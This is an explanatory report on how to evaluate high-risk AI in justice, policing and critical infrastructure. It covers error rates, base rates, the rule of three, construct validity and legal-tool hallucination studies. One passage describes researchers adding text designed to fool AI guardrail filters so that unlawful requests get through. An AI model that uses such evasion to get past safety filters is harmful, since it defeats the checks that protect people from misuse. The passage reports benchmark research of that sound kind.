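# Evaluating high-risk AI in justice, law enforcement and critical infrastructure beyond conversational tests

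## The systems in question and the basic terms of testing

Police forces, courts and the operators of power, water and transport networks use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, estimate risks, draft documents and monitor equipment. A mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, a fair hearing or electricity. The European Union's 2024 AI Act therefore classes many of these uses as high-risk, meaning that it permits them only if they meet strict requirements.

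Evaluating a system means gathering evidence about how it behaves to judge whether it is good enough for a stated use. The familiar method for chatbots is a conversational test, in which the evaluator sends a language model written prompts and grades its replies. Much of the AI in policing and infrastructure does not take prompts or write replies. Of the four systems described below, only the one that drafts judgments could be tested this way.

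### Four systems

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, parks vans with cameras in the street and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a High Court ruling on the force's policy, describes how this live facial recognition works. Software converts each watchlist photograph into a set of numbers called a biometric template, and does the same for every face that passes close enough for a usable image. It then computes a similarity score between the templates. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the software raises an alert, and specially trained officers look at the images and decide whether to act. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template.

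A false match harms the passer-by who is wrongly identified. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him and, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. When the system misses a wanted person, the harm falls on anyone that person goes on to hurt, and nobody at the scene learns of the error.

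Dutch probation officers used OxRec, a score for the risk of reoffending, until the probation service paused it in February 2026. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as age, previous offences, education and health. A formula weights the answers, adds them up and gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, with separate figures for violent offences. The officer considers this alongside their own assessment and writes a report for the client, the prosecutor and the judge. A defendant may face harsher conditions than the case deserves if the score is too high, and the next victim may be left exposed if it is too low. The Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, also counts both suspects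 and the public among those with a stake in such algorithms.

A language model that drafts judgments takes in the case file, the parties' arguments and the judge's instructions, and returns a draft that the judge edits and signs. The draft may read fluently but cite a precedent that does not exist or leave out one side's best argument. Such errors harm the litigant if the judge does not notice them.

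An anomaly detector in an electricity control room analyses operating data from the grid to detect unusual patterns. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, guidance from the European Commission, describes one that warns the control centre of a present or expected incident so that an operator can switch loads and prevent an outage. Whether the Act classifies such a detector as high-risk depends on how much the grid's safety relies on it. A missed fault can leave a district without power. A false warning doesn't cause an outage, as the Service Desk points out, but repeated false warnings may make an operator slower to act on later ones.

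### Right answers, thresholds and calibration

To count errors, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is the correct answer for each output. Officers using the camera van have only part of it, because they can check the people who triggered an alert but do not know how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering one. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British forces, therefore says that a force can measure its detection rate only by "seeding", which means putting known people, such as its own staff, on a special watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

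The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used recordings of such an exercise from 2022. During five real deployments, 401 volunteers wearing badges walked past the cameras, and a barcode scan logged each pass. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the results of running the footage through a different company's software. Recordings reused this way serve as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

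The ground truth for a reoffending score is whether the person reoffends, which may not be known for up to two years, and the score can change that outcome. If a high score leads to treatment and the treatment works, the person does not reoffend and the prediction looks wrong. Similarly, if a grid operator switches loads after a warning and no outage follows, it may be impossible to tell whether the warning was false or the operator prevented a fault. A clerk can check whether each case cited in a draft judgment exists, but the ruling as a whole has no single correct version, because two competent judges may write different, equally sound rulings.

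Where ground truth is available, every output that amounts to an alarm or no alarm falls into one of four groups. A true positive is an alarm raised when the thing the system is meant to detect is present, and a false positive is an alarm raised when it is absent. A false negative is a failure to raise an alarm when it is present, and a true negative is the correct absence of an alarm.

The balance between false alarms and misses depends on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or assigns a category. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses, so an error rate means little without its threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* puts the force's threshold at 0.6 or more, typically 0.64.

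OxRec also uses thresholds. A 30% chance of any reoffending within two years counts as medium risk, while a 30% chance of violent reoffending counts as high. The Algorithm Register calls these cut-offs scientifically based. Data can show how many errors of each kind a cut-off will produce, but someone still has to weigh the harms and decide how many wrongly labelled people to accept for each offender correctly flagged.

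A score that is a probability can also be checked for calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the people scored at 30%, about 30% should go on to reoffend. Calibration is necessary for such a score but far from sufficient. If a quarter of all clients reoffend, a formula that gives everyone 25% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate higher-risk clients from lower-risk ones. Calibration in one population also may not hold in another. OxRec's developers built it on Swedish data, so its calibration had to be checked on Dutch data before the probation service could rely on its percentages.

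### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing being looked for is present. When it is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a grid runs for 10,000 hours and has a fault in 10 of them. A detector catches 9 of the faults but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the normal hours, which is about 100 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
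|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal hours | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All hours | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of some 109 alarms are real, or about 8%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of hours, compared with 99.0% for this one.

The general formula takes the detection rate *d*, the false alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*:

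share of alarms that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With ten times as many faults, almost half of the same detector's alarms would be real. To reach half at the original fault rate, its makers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 normal hours to about 1 in 1,100.

The same arithmetic applies to police figures. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on 29 December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces and raised 11 alerts, all entered as true. The College of Policing suggests that false alerts should stay at or below 1 in 1,000 people in most deployments. A system at that limit would have raised about 34 false alerts that day, or about three for every true one. The register has no column for people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, so the real base rate is unknown.

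Two London police operations using live facial recognition had almost identical false alert rates but very different results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, a rate of 0.0003%, along with 962 arrests. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The system had produced only one alert, which was false, so the false alert rate was also about 0.0003% of faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly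 from the system. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the cameras missed them. Alert counts can't show which explanation is right, but a seeding test, in which volunteers added to the watchlist walk past the cameras, could.

An older dispute also comes from the choice of denominator. DIGIT compared the Metropolitan Police's claim of one false alert per 1,000 faces with an independent report that called the technology 81% inaccurate. The force divided false alerts by the number of people who walked past, while critics divided them by the number of matches. Big Brother Watch, for example, counted 150 false matches among the force's first 175. Both kinds of figure can be correct. Someone deciding whether to accept the cameras in a street may care most about errors per face, while an officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

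### What a clean record proves

A test with few cases gives an imprecise estimate. If a system detects nine of ten faults, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

When a system passes every trial, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate can be claimed. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A thousand independent trials without a failure therefore support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about 0.3% of the time.

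The Metropolitan Police stress that none of their 10 false alerts led to an arrest. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of arrests after false alerts at 30%, and the exact calculation, which is better for such a small *n*, puts it at 26%. The record is good, but it is still compatible with officers arresting the wrong person after one in four false alerts.

The rule requires many test cases when failures are rare. To show that a grid detector misses no more than one fault in 1,000, an operator would need to test it on about 3,000 real faults without a single miss. At a hypothetical rate of 10 faults in 10,000 hours, one grid would take around 340 years to produce that many.

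Independence is hard to achieve in practice. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's footage were told to make ten walks each, and ten walks by the same person on the same afternoon provide less information than one walk each by ten people. Every day of filming was also bright and sunny, so the footage could not show how the software performs in rain or darkness, however many walks it included.

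### Four questions

Evaluators can assess whether a component works, whether the whole system works in its setting, whether using it improves outcomes, and whether its use is lawful and accountable. Evidence on one of these questions may not answer the other three.

The National Physical Laboratory tested a component. It measured which faces the algorithm matched and expressly left out what officers do with an alert.

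OxRec shows that a component can be validated and still fail in its setting. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool was validated on Dutch data before probation officers began to use it, but the inspectorate later found swapped formulas in the software. An official press release carried by Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* says that the tool is used about 44,000 times a year and that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. The setting also includes people, who can correct a false alert or make its effects worse, and a test of the algorithm will not reveal which they will do. Of the 10 people whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged, officers left four alone and spoke to six for under five minutes. But South West Londoner reports that officers held Thompson for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents.

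Whether the cameras reduce crime is a separate question. The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reports that police made 170 arrests during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and credited the technology with a 10.5% fall in crime from the same months a year earlier. Crime might have fallen anyway, and only a comparison with similar places that had no cameras would help to separate the cameras' effect from other causes.

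Lawfulness is judged on different evidence from effectiveness. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use facial recognition cameras. The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026. It said it was not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool, and it refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because they did not bear on the legal issue. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, nonetheless said afterwards that the judgment showed accuracy had been part of the design from the beginning. Accountability requires that the people affected can find out what part a system played and contest it. A Dutch defendant could see the OxRec result in an appendix to the probation report, but nothing there would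 have revealed that the formulas had been swapped.

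## What a conversational test measures and why it is not enough here

### How a conversational test is built

To test a language model with prompts, an evaluator must first decide what property to measure, then find questions and a scoring rule to stand in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, calls these the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. For a model that drafts judgments, the phenomenon might be fidelity to the case file, the task might be to summarise case files, and the metric might be a list of facts that each summary must contain.

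Designers wrote at least some of the questions by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, reused material from older benchmarks in 42.6%, and had a language model generate questions in 31.2%. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model, sometimes several times, because the model's answer to the same prompt can vary.

Grading is easy when there is one short correct answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. For longer replies, the evaluator can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a person or a second language model, called the judge, apply it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, used a judge model that received the question, the reply and a reference answer or rubric, and returned yes or no. Another company's model then checked the replies that the judge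 had failed and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. This check did not cover the replies that the judge had passed, so it could not show how many of those were wrong.

In tests with several turns, another model usually plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to return an order. The model under test talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a shop's database, and has to follow the shop's policies. It passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the model's replies contain all the required information. A program checks the replies by searching them for specified text.

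### What Poly-Guard's law-enforcement items test

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests guardrail models, which are filters that label the text going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. It has more than 100,000 items based on over 150 policy documents. It is one of the benchmarks with "EU AI Act" or "law enforcement" among their categories, which a buyer could easily mistake for tests of police AI.

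For the AI Act, Kang and colleagues drew up 27 risk categories containing 88 rules. Law enforcement is one of the sectors covered, alongside education, employment and border control. They produced the violating requests in two ways:

- They gave a language model a category and a rule, and told it to write 20 realistic requests for help with something that would break the rule, without making the violation obvious.
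- They collected more than 20,000 question-and-answer paths from an online compliance checker for the Act, selected those that ended in a prohibited system, and had a model turn them into requests.

In one published example, the technology chief of a fictional start-up called CitizenRank asks for help refining an algorithm that rates citizens on their finances and social behaviour. The filter should label this request unsafe. A model also wrote lawful requests on equally sensitive subjects, which the filter should let through. The AI Act part has 2,700 single requests and 2,700 conversations.

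A law-enforcement item therefore measures whether a text filter recognises a written request for help with an unlawful police system. That is useful to know about a chatbot, and the results were not reassuring. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian did best of the 19 filters on the AI Act items. It caught 79% of the violating requests and scored 68 out of 100 on F1, which also penalises false alarms. Kang and colleagues then took requests that five leading filters had all caught and added text designed to fool the filters. Between 32% and 78% of the AI Act requests then got through, depending on the filter.

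A conversational test does not compare faces with a watchlist, so a police force could buy a face matcher with a very high false alert rate from a company whose chatbot filter got a perfect score.

The newer dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) uses real cases, but still only as text. One item summarises ROBORDER, an EU-funded project that explored face and gait recognition at the Union's external borders from 2017 to 2020, years before the Act existed. The dataset labels the project as compliant with the Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Such an item can test whether a model applies a legal rule to a paragraph as the dataset's makers did, but it contains no data on how often the prototypes mistook one traveller for another.

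### Construct validity

Reading a filter's score as evidence about police cameras is a mistake about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly. Bean and colleagues distinguish several aspects of construct validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible measure, content validity if it covers all the important parts of the phenomenon, ecological validity if it resembles the real setting, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance.

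Two further aspects of validity are that scores should correlate with those from other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with those from tests of different things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to mathematics benchmarks. If several of them measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate, and a statistical model can estimate the underlying ability. This can show that benchmarks agree with one another, but establishing whether the shared ability is useful in a control room (predictive validity) requires comparing scores with performance in control rooms.

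Bean and colleagues examined how much attention benchmark designers pay to these matters. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just 53.4% provided any evidence of construct validity.

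Some of these answers are judgement calls. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore rough, but even a generous correction would leave complete real-world tasks in a small minority. The review's eight recommendations include defining the phenomenon precisely, testing unrelated skills such as output formatting separately, and choosing questions that represent the whole range of the task.

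### Systems without a dialogue

Better construct validity would improve conversational tests, but there are broader reasons not to rely on them for high-risk systems. Many of these systems do not converse with users. The harm comes from the decision that follows an output, so an evaluation should cover the software together with its users and institution. A few hundred test items also cannot show that a failure is rare. If these reasons hold, a good conversational score may still be useful, but it is not enough evidence to put such a system into use.

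Many of the high-risk systems in these fields, such as face matchers and formulas that predict reoffending, do not hold conversations. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, found that benchmarking focuses too much on text models and on testing them only once. The review also points out that benchmarks are meant to inform the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so a poor choice of benchmark could have legal consequences.

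Benchmarks need not be conversational. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, used footage to test face recognition. The argument here is only against treating prompts and replies as the general method of evaluation.

A power grid's fault detectors need their own test even if operators consult them through a language model. As language models spread, grid operators may soon ask an assistant to read the detectors for them, and that dialogue could be tested. But if a detector misses a fault, the assistant answers correctly when it reports "no alarm", even though the district loses power.

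### From the output to the decision

The harm from a wrong output depends on what people do next. Some of the Metropolitan Police's false alerts, for example, led to a street stop, while others led to nothing. Testing outputs is still worthwhile, because the problem starts with wrong outputs and catching them takes less work than following every decision. But an evaluator often cannot tell how bad an output is without knowing who will act on it.

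*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with advice on health and money. The researchers collected replies from three leading models and had a judge model rate their safety from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. Without the profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". With it, the same replies fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, such as people with compounding problems of debt, illness or isolation. For users with few vulnerabilities, they stayed at 5 or 6. The study was exploratory and did not check the judge against human ratings on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Courts and police forces also deal with many people in difficult circumstances, and a grader who sees only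 the text cannot allow for those circumstances.

### Software, users and institution

If the decision matters, the evaluator has to look at the people who make it and the rules they work under. One practical objection is that a test of the software alone gives the same result wherever someone runs it, so buyers can compare products and trace a fault to its source. Courts differ, and nobody can test a system in all of them. Besides, a conversational test can include simulated users.

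Component tests have these advantages and belong in an evaluation of the whole arrangement. Simulated users provide much weaker evidence. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the τ-Bench agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do a sample of 18 tasks with the same agent. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate in simulation was 60%.

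The simulation was also less accurate for some groups of users than for others. Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English completed 39.4% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 20.3 percentage points for the Black speakers and 11.7 for the white speakers. A public body that relied on the simulation would have been most misled about the people the agent served worst. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the tasks were in retail, so the exact figures will not carry over to a court or a current model.

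Newer work suggests that the problem remains. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), simulated users write more fluently than real ones and are easier to satisfy, which may make chatbots look better than they are. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour. Simulators are also hard to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered simulators to favour particular agents. Those agents' scores and ranks changed substantially, but the results of the available checks on the conversations changed only slightly.

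### Could benchmarks be made realistic?

None of this shows that a realistic benchmark is impossible. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, worked out what one would need if a public body wanted to use it to judge AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. They drew on research in public administration and automation. They speak of six criteria, but name and score five:

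| Criterion | What the benchmark should do |
|---|---|
| Process-based | Test meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as steps in a real process do |
| Realistic | Use real tasks, tools and constraints, in realistic proportions |
| Public-sector-specific | Test work that public bodies do, or work under equally strict rules |
| Cost | Report what the agent costs to run |
| Fairness | Report how results differ between groups of people |

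Past failures of government algorithms are one reason for evaluating whole processes. Rystrøm and colleagues cite studies of such failures, including the Dutch benefits scandal, that attribute them to focusing too much on the moment of decision and too little on the steps before and after it.

The researchers found more than 1,300 papers in a search for work on agent benchmarks and used a language model to label each one against the criteria. To validate this process, they labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each, and revised the definitions and instructions over three rounds.

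No benchmark met every criterion. The largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and reported metrics. Only eight process-based benchmarks dealt specifically with public-sector work, in areas such as judicial administration, logistics and security. Of all the papers, 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness. Cost was reported in 20.7% and fairness in 1.9%, with one paper reporting both.

The pipeline agreed closely with the human labels on cost, fairness and public-sector relevance, but poorly on whether a benchmark was process-based. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this does not threaten their main finding, because the model was generally more lenient than the human labellers. It was more lenient on process and realism, but stricter on public-sector relevance. It labelled 15.2% of the sample as relevant, compared with 23.5% for the human labellers, so there may be more than eight relevant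 benchmarks. The main finding is still fairly safe, because a complete benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness, and almost none do.

The criteria are also an ideal, set without considering whether anyone could afford to meet them. Rystrøm and colleagues recommend using them as a scale, where a public body learns more from a benchmark that meets more of the criteria. They also accept that general benchmarks, such as tests of whether a model follows a required format, can be informative.

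Some benchmark designers do much better than average on consistency. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports five checks on its own benchmark. Only 79% of single runs gave the same verdict on all three repetitions, but averaging removed most of the noise, and the models ranked almost the same on new tasks as on the old ones. The score is therefore a dependable measure of performance on those tasks, but how well they represent a particular workplace remains unknown.

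Making the prompts more realistic is not enough either. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each prompt. They first used the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention, then those that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap between the ratings with and without the full profile, so the grader needed information that a realistic prompt did not contain.

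A designer could also add real case files, working officers and the pressures of an ordinary shift. The test would then produce better evidence, but it would be close to a field trial, with much of the cost that made people prefer a benchmark.

### Why a few hundred passes are not enough

Even a perfectly realistic test must be large to provide useful evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 500 independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. At 44,000 uses a year, the volume reported for OxRec, that would still allow up to 264 failures a year. To show that a tool used this often fails less than once a year on average, an evaluator would need about 132,000 trials without a failure. The same calculation applies to failure-free operating hours in infrastructure.

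Most benchmarks don't measure repeated success, but Kelly and colleagues at Google designed one that does. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four versions of the same simple task, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answers every question six times. A family's score is the chance that, when four of the six answers to each question are drawn at random, all sixteen are correct. A single wrong answer therefore lowers the score sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right, one question has five correct answers out of six. Only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers from those six avoid the wrong one, so the family's score drops from 1 to one third.

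| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth of 18, was less than 7 points behind the leader on a single try but 29 points behind when every try had to be right. Part of its deficit came from refusals, which count as failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, which matters if anyone proposes using a general-purpose model to read camera images or gauges.

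These percentages show how much inconsistency a single-try score can miss. They are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more reliable, since individual human testers solved 90.8% of the original questions in the final set.

Repeating a question is a poor substitute for asking new ones. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all sixteen right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Sixteen answers within a family therefore provide much less information than sixteen independent trials.

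An evaluator could use a model to generate 132,000 new questions, and Poly-Guard shows that datasets of this size are feasible, but the resulting bound would apply only to the kinds of questions the generator produces. If the real danger is a badly scanned witness statement or two defendants with the same name, and the generator never writes such a case, more questions will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Benchmarks built from existing data can have the same weakness. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the designers had taken all their items from readily available datasets.

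### Cheap tests as a screen

The best argument for conversational tests is that they are cheap and fast. Developers can run them throughout a model's development, as Eriksson and colleagues note, and a buyer can run the same set on ten products in an afternoon. Failures are more informative than passes. Inventing precedents in 50 of 500 realistic prompts is enough to show that a drafting model is unfit for a court, but inventing none shows only that its rate on such prompts is probably below 0.6%.

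Such a screen works only if systems that fail the test also tend to fail in use. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, participants completed nearly a third of the tasks that the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, so a strict cut-off based on the simulation could have rejected a usable product.

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar call benchmarks snapshots and want developers to test each product's workflow with real users before and after release. They have a commercial interest in this, because Chowdhury founded a company that builds the infrastructure for such evaluations, but their advice is still sensible for a court choosing a drafting tool. The court could use a few hundred prompts to cut ten products to three, then spend most of its evaluation budget on watching its own clerks and judges work with those three on real files.

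## Language models that draft for judges and police officers

Tools that write legal text are the hardest case for the argument against relying on conversational tests, because they produce a written reply that an evaluator can grade. Judges already use such tools. Nearly one in four US federal judges who responded to a December 2025 survey used AI daily or weekly, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. Only 112 of the 502 judges sampled responded, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), so the true share may be lower if AI users were more likely to respond. PYMNTS reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

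How far a text test can go depends on the task.

| Task | A text test can check | It cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding law | Whether cited cases exist and support the point | Whether the reader looks them up |
| Summarising evidence | Which facts are missing or invented | Whether the judge returns to the file |
| Drafting a judgment | Whether the result changes when only irrelevant facts change | Whether the draft sways the judge |
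| Writing a police report or transcript | Whether the text matches the recording | Whether the officer notices a mistake |

### Finding law

A hallucination is a confident statement with no basis in the sources, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, is the best-known measurement for legal research tools, but it is now dated. The researchers fixed their questions in advance and tested products that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up legal documents and write an answer from them. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how language models handle missing legal authority, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West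 & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these figures because the study appears to have used older versions of the products.

Newer tests still find many errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but it answered "yes" too often, and half of those answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered "no" too often and missed 71% of the laws. A lawyer can catch a false "yes" by reading the statute, but when a tool misses a law, the lawyer has no statute to check.

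The answer key had errors too, although government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling it. When Afane and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes of their own tool, STARA, they found that many were laws the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the fair comparison is between those tools' scores and STARA's 83%. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool to fit its 300-character limit, though a paying customer would face the same limit.

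Low error rates per statement can add up to high error rates per document. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split the answers of eight experimental systems into separate claims and checked each one. The 317 questions concerned EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, 1.5% of claims about data protection lacked support. But its answers averaged 18 claims, far fewer than a judgment contains, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. In the worst system, nearly half of the answers did.

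The individual percentages need some caution. For the best system on the civil code, the stricter count, which includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, was 16.6% of answers. That is twice the looser count of 8.3%, although a stricter count should be lower.

Newer models don't always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the earliest models, 1.23% in the best 2024 model and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The test included no models from 2026.

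Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name. A real case can still be irrelevant, overruled or from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether each authority supports the claim made for it, in that court and on that date. This test still examines text, but it requires a lawyer's judgement as well as a database.

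Lawyers make mistakes too, so an AI tool's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and a control group of lawyers. One product, Alexi, was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored within four points of one another. The market leaders were not in the study, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the results don't show how the tools most lawyers use would have performed.

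None of these tests measures whether readers would catch the errors, and many readers evidently do not. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Warnings help only sometimes. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked the summaries more often, but not the mathematics.

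### Summarising evidence

An evaluator can test a summary of witness testimony by listing the important facts, counting how many the summary contains, and marking every sentence that the testimony does not support. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as unavoidable and uses this kind of check to show the person reviewing a summary which facts are missing and which claims lack support.

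The difficulty is deciding which facts matter, because the parties often disagree about that. A delivery date may seem trivial until the defendant argues that the claim came too late, so lawyers for both sides should contribute to the list of facts. Even then, the test covers only the summary. A judge who trusts the summary may never read the testimony, and nothing in the summary would show that a fact is missing.

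Summaries can also hide the cause of a wrong decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, too long for the model to read at once, so they had it summarise the judgment and decide from the summary. They acknowledge that a summary may drop details critical to the legal analysis.

### Drafting a judgment

That experiment, first reported in January 2025, repeated one that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which should not matter legally, and whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the resulting four versions.

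GPT-4o mostly followed the earlier ruling, and sympathy for the defendant had little effect on its decisions. When the earlier ruling supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 40% of the judges did. In this respect it resembled the 91 law students who also did the experiment. The judges' figures are imprecise because only about eight judges saw each version. GPT-4o's 100 runs all come from one model, so they are not 100 independent decisions.

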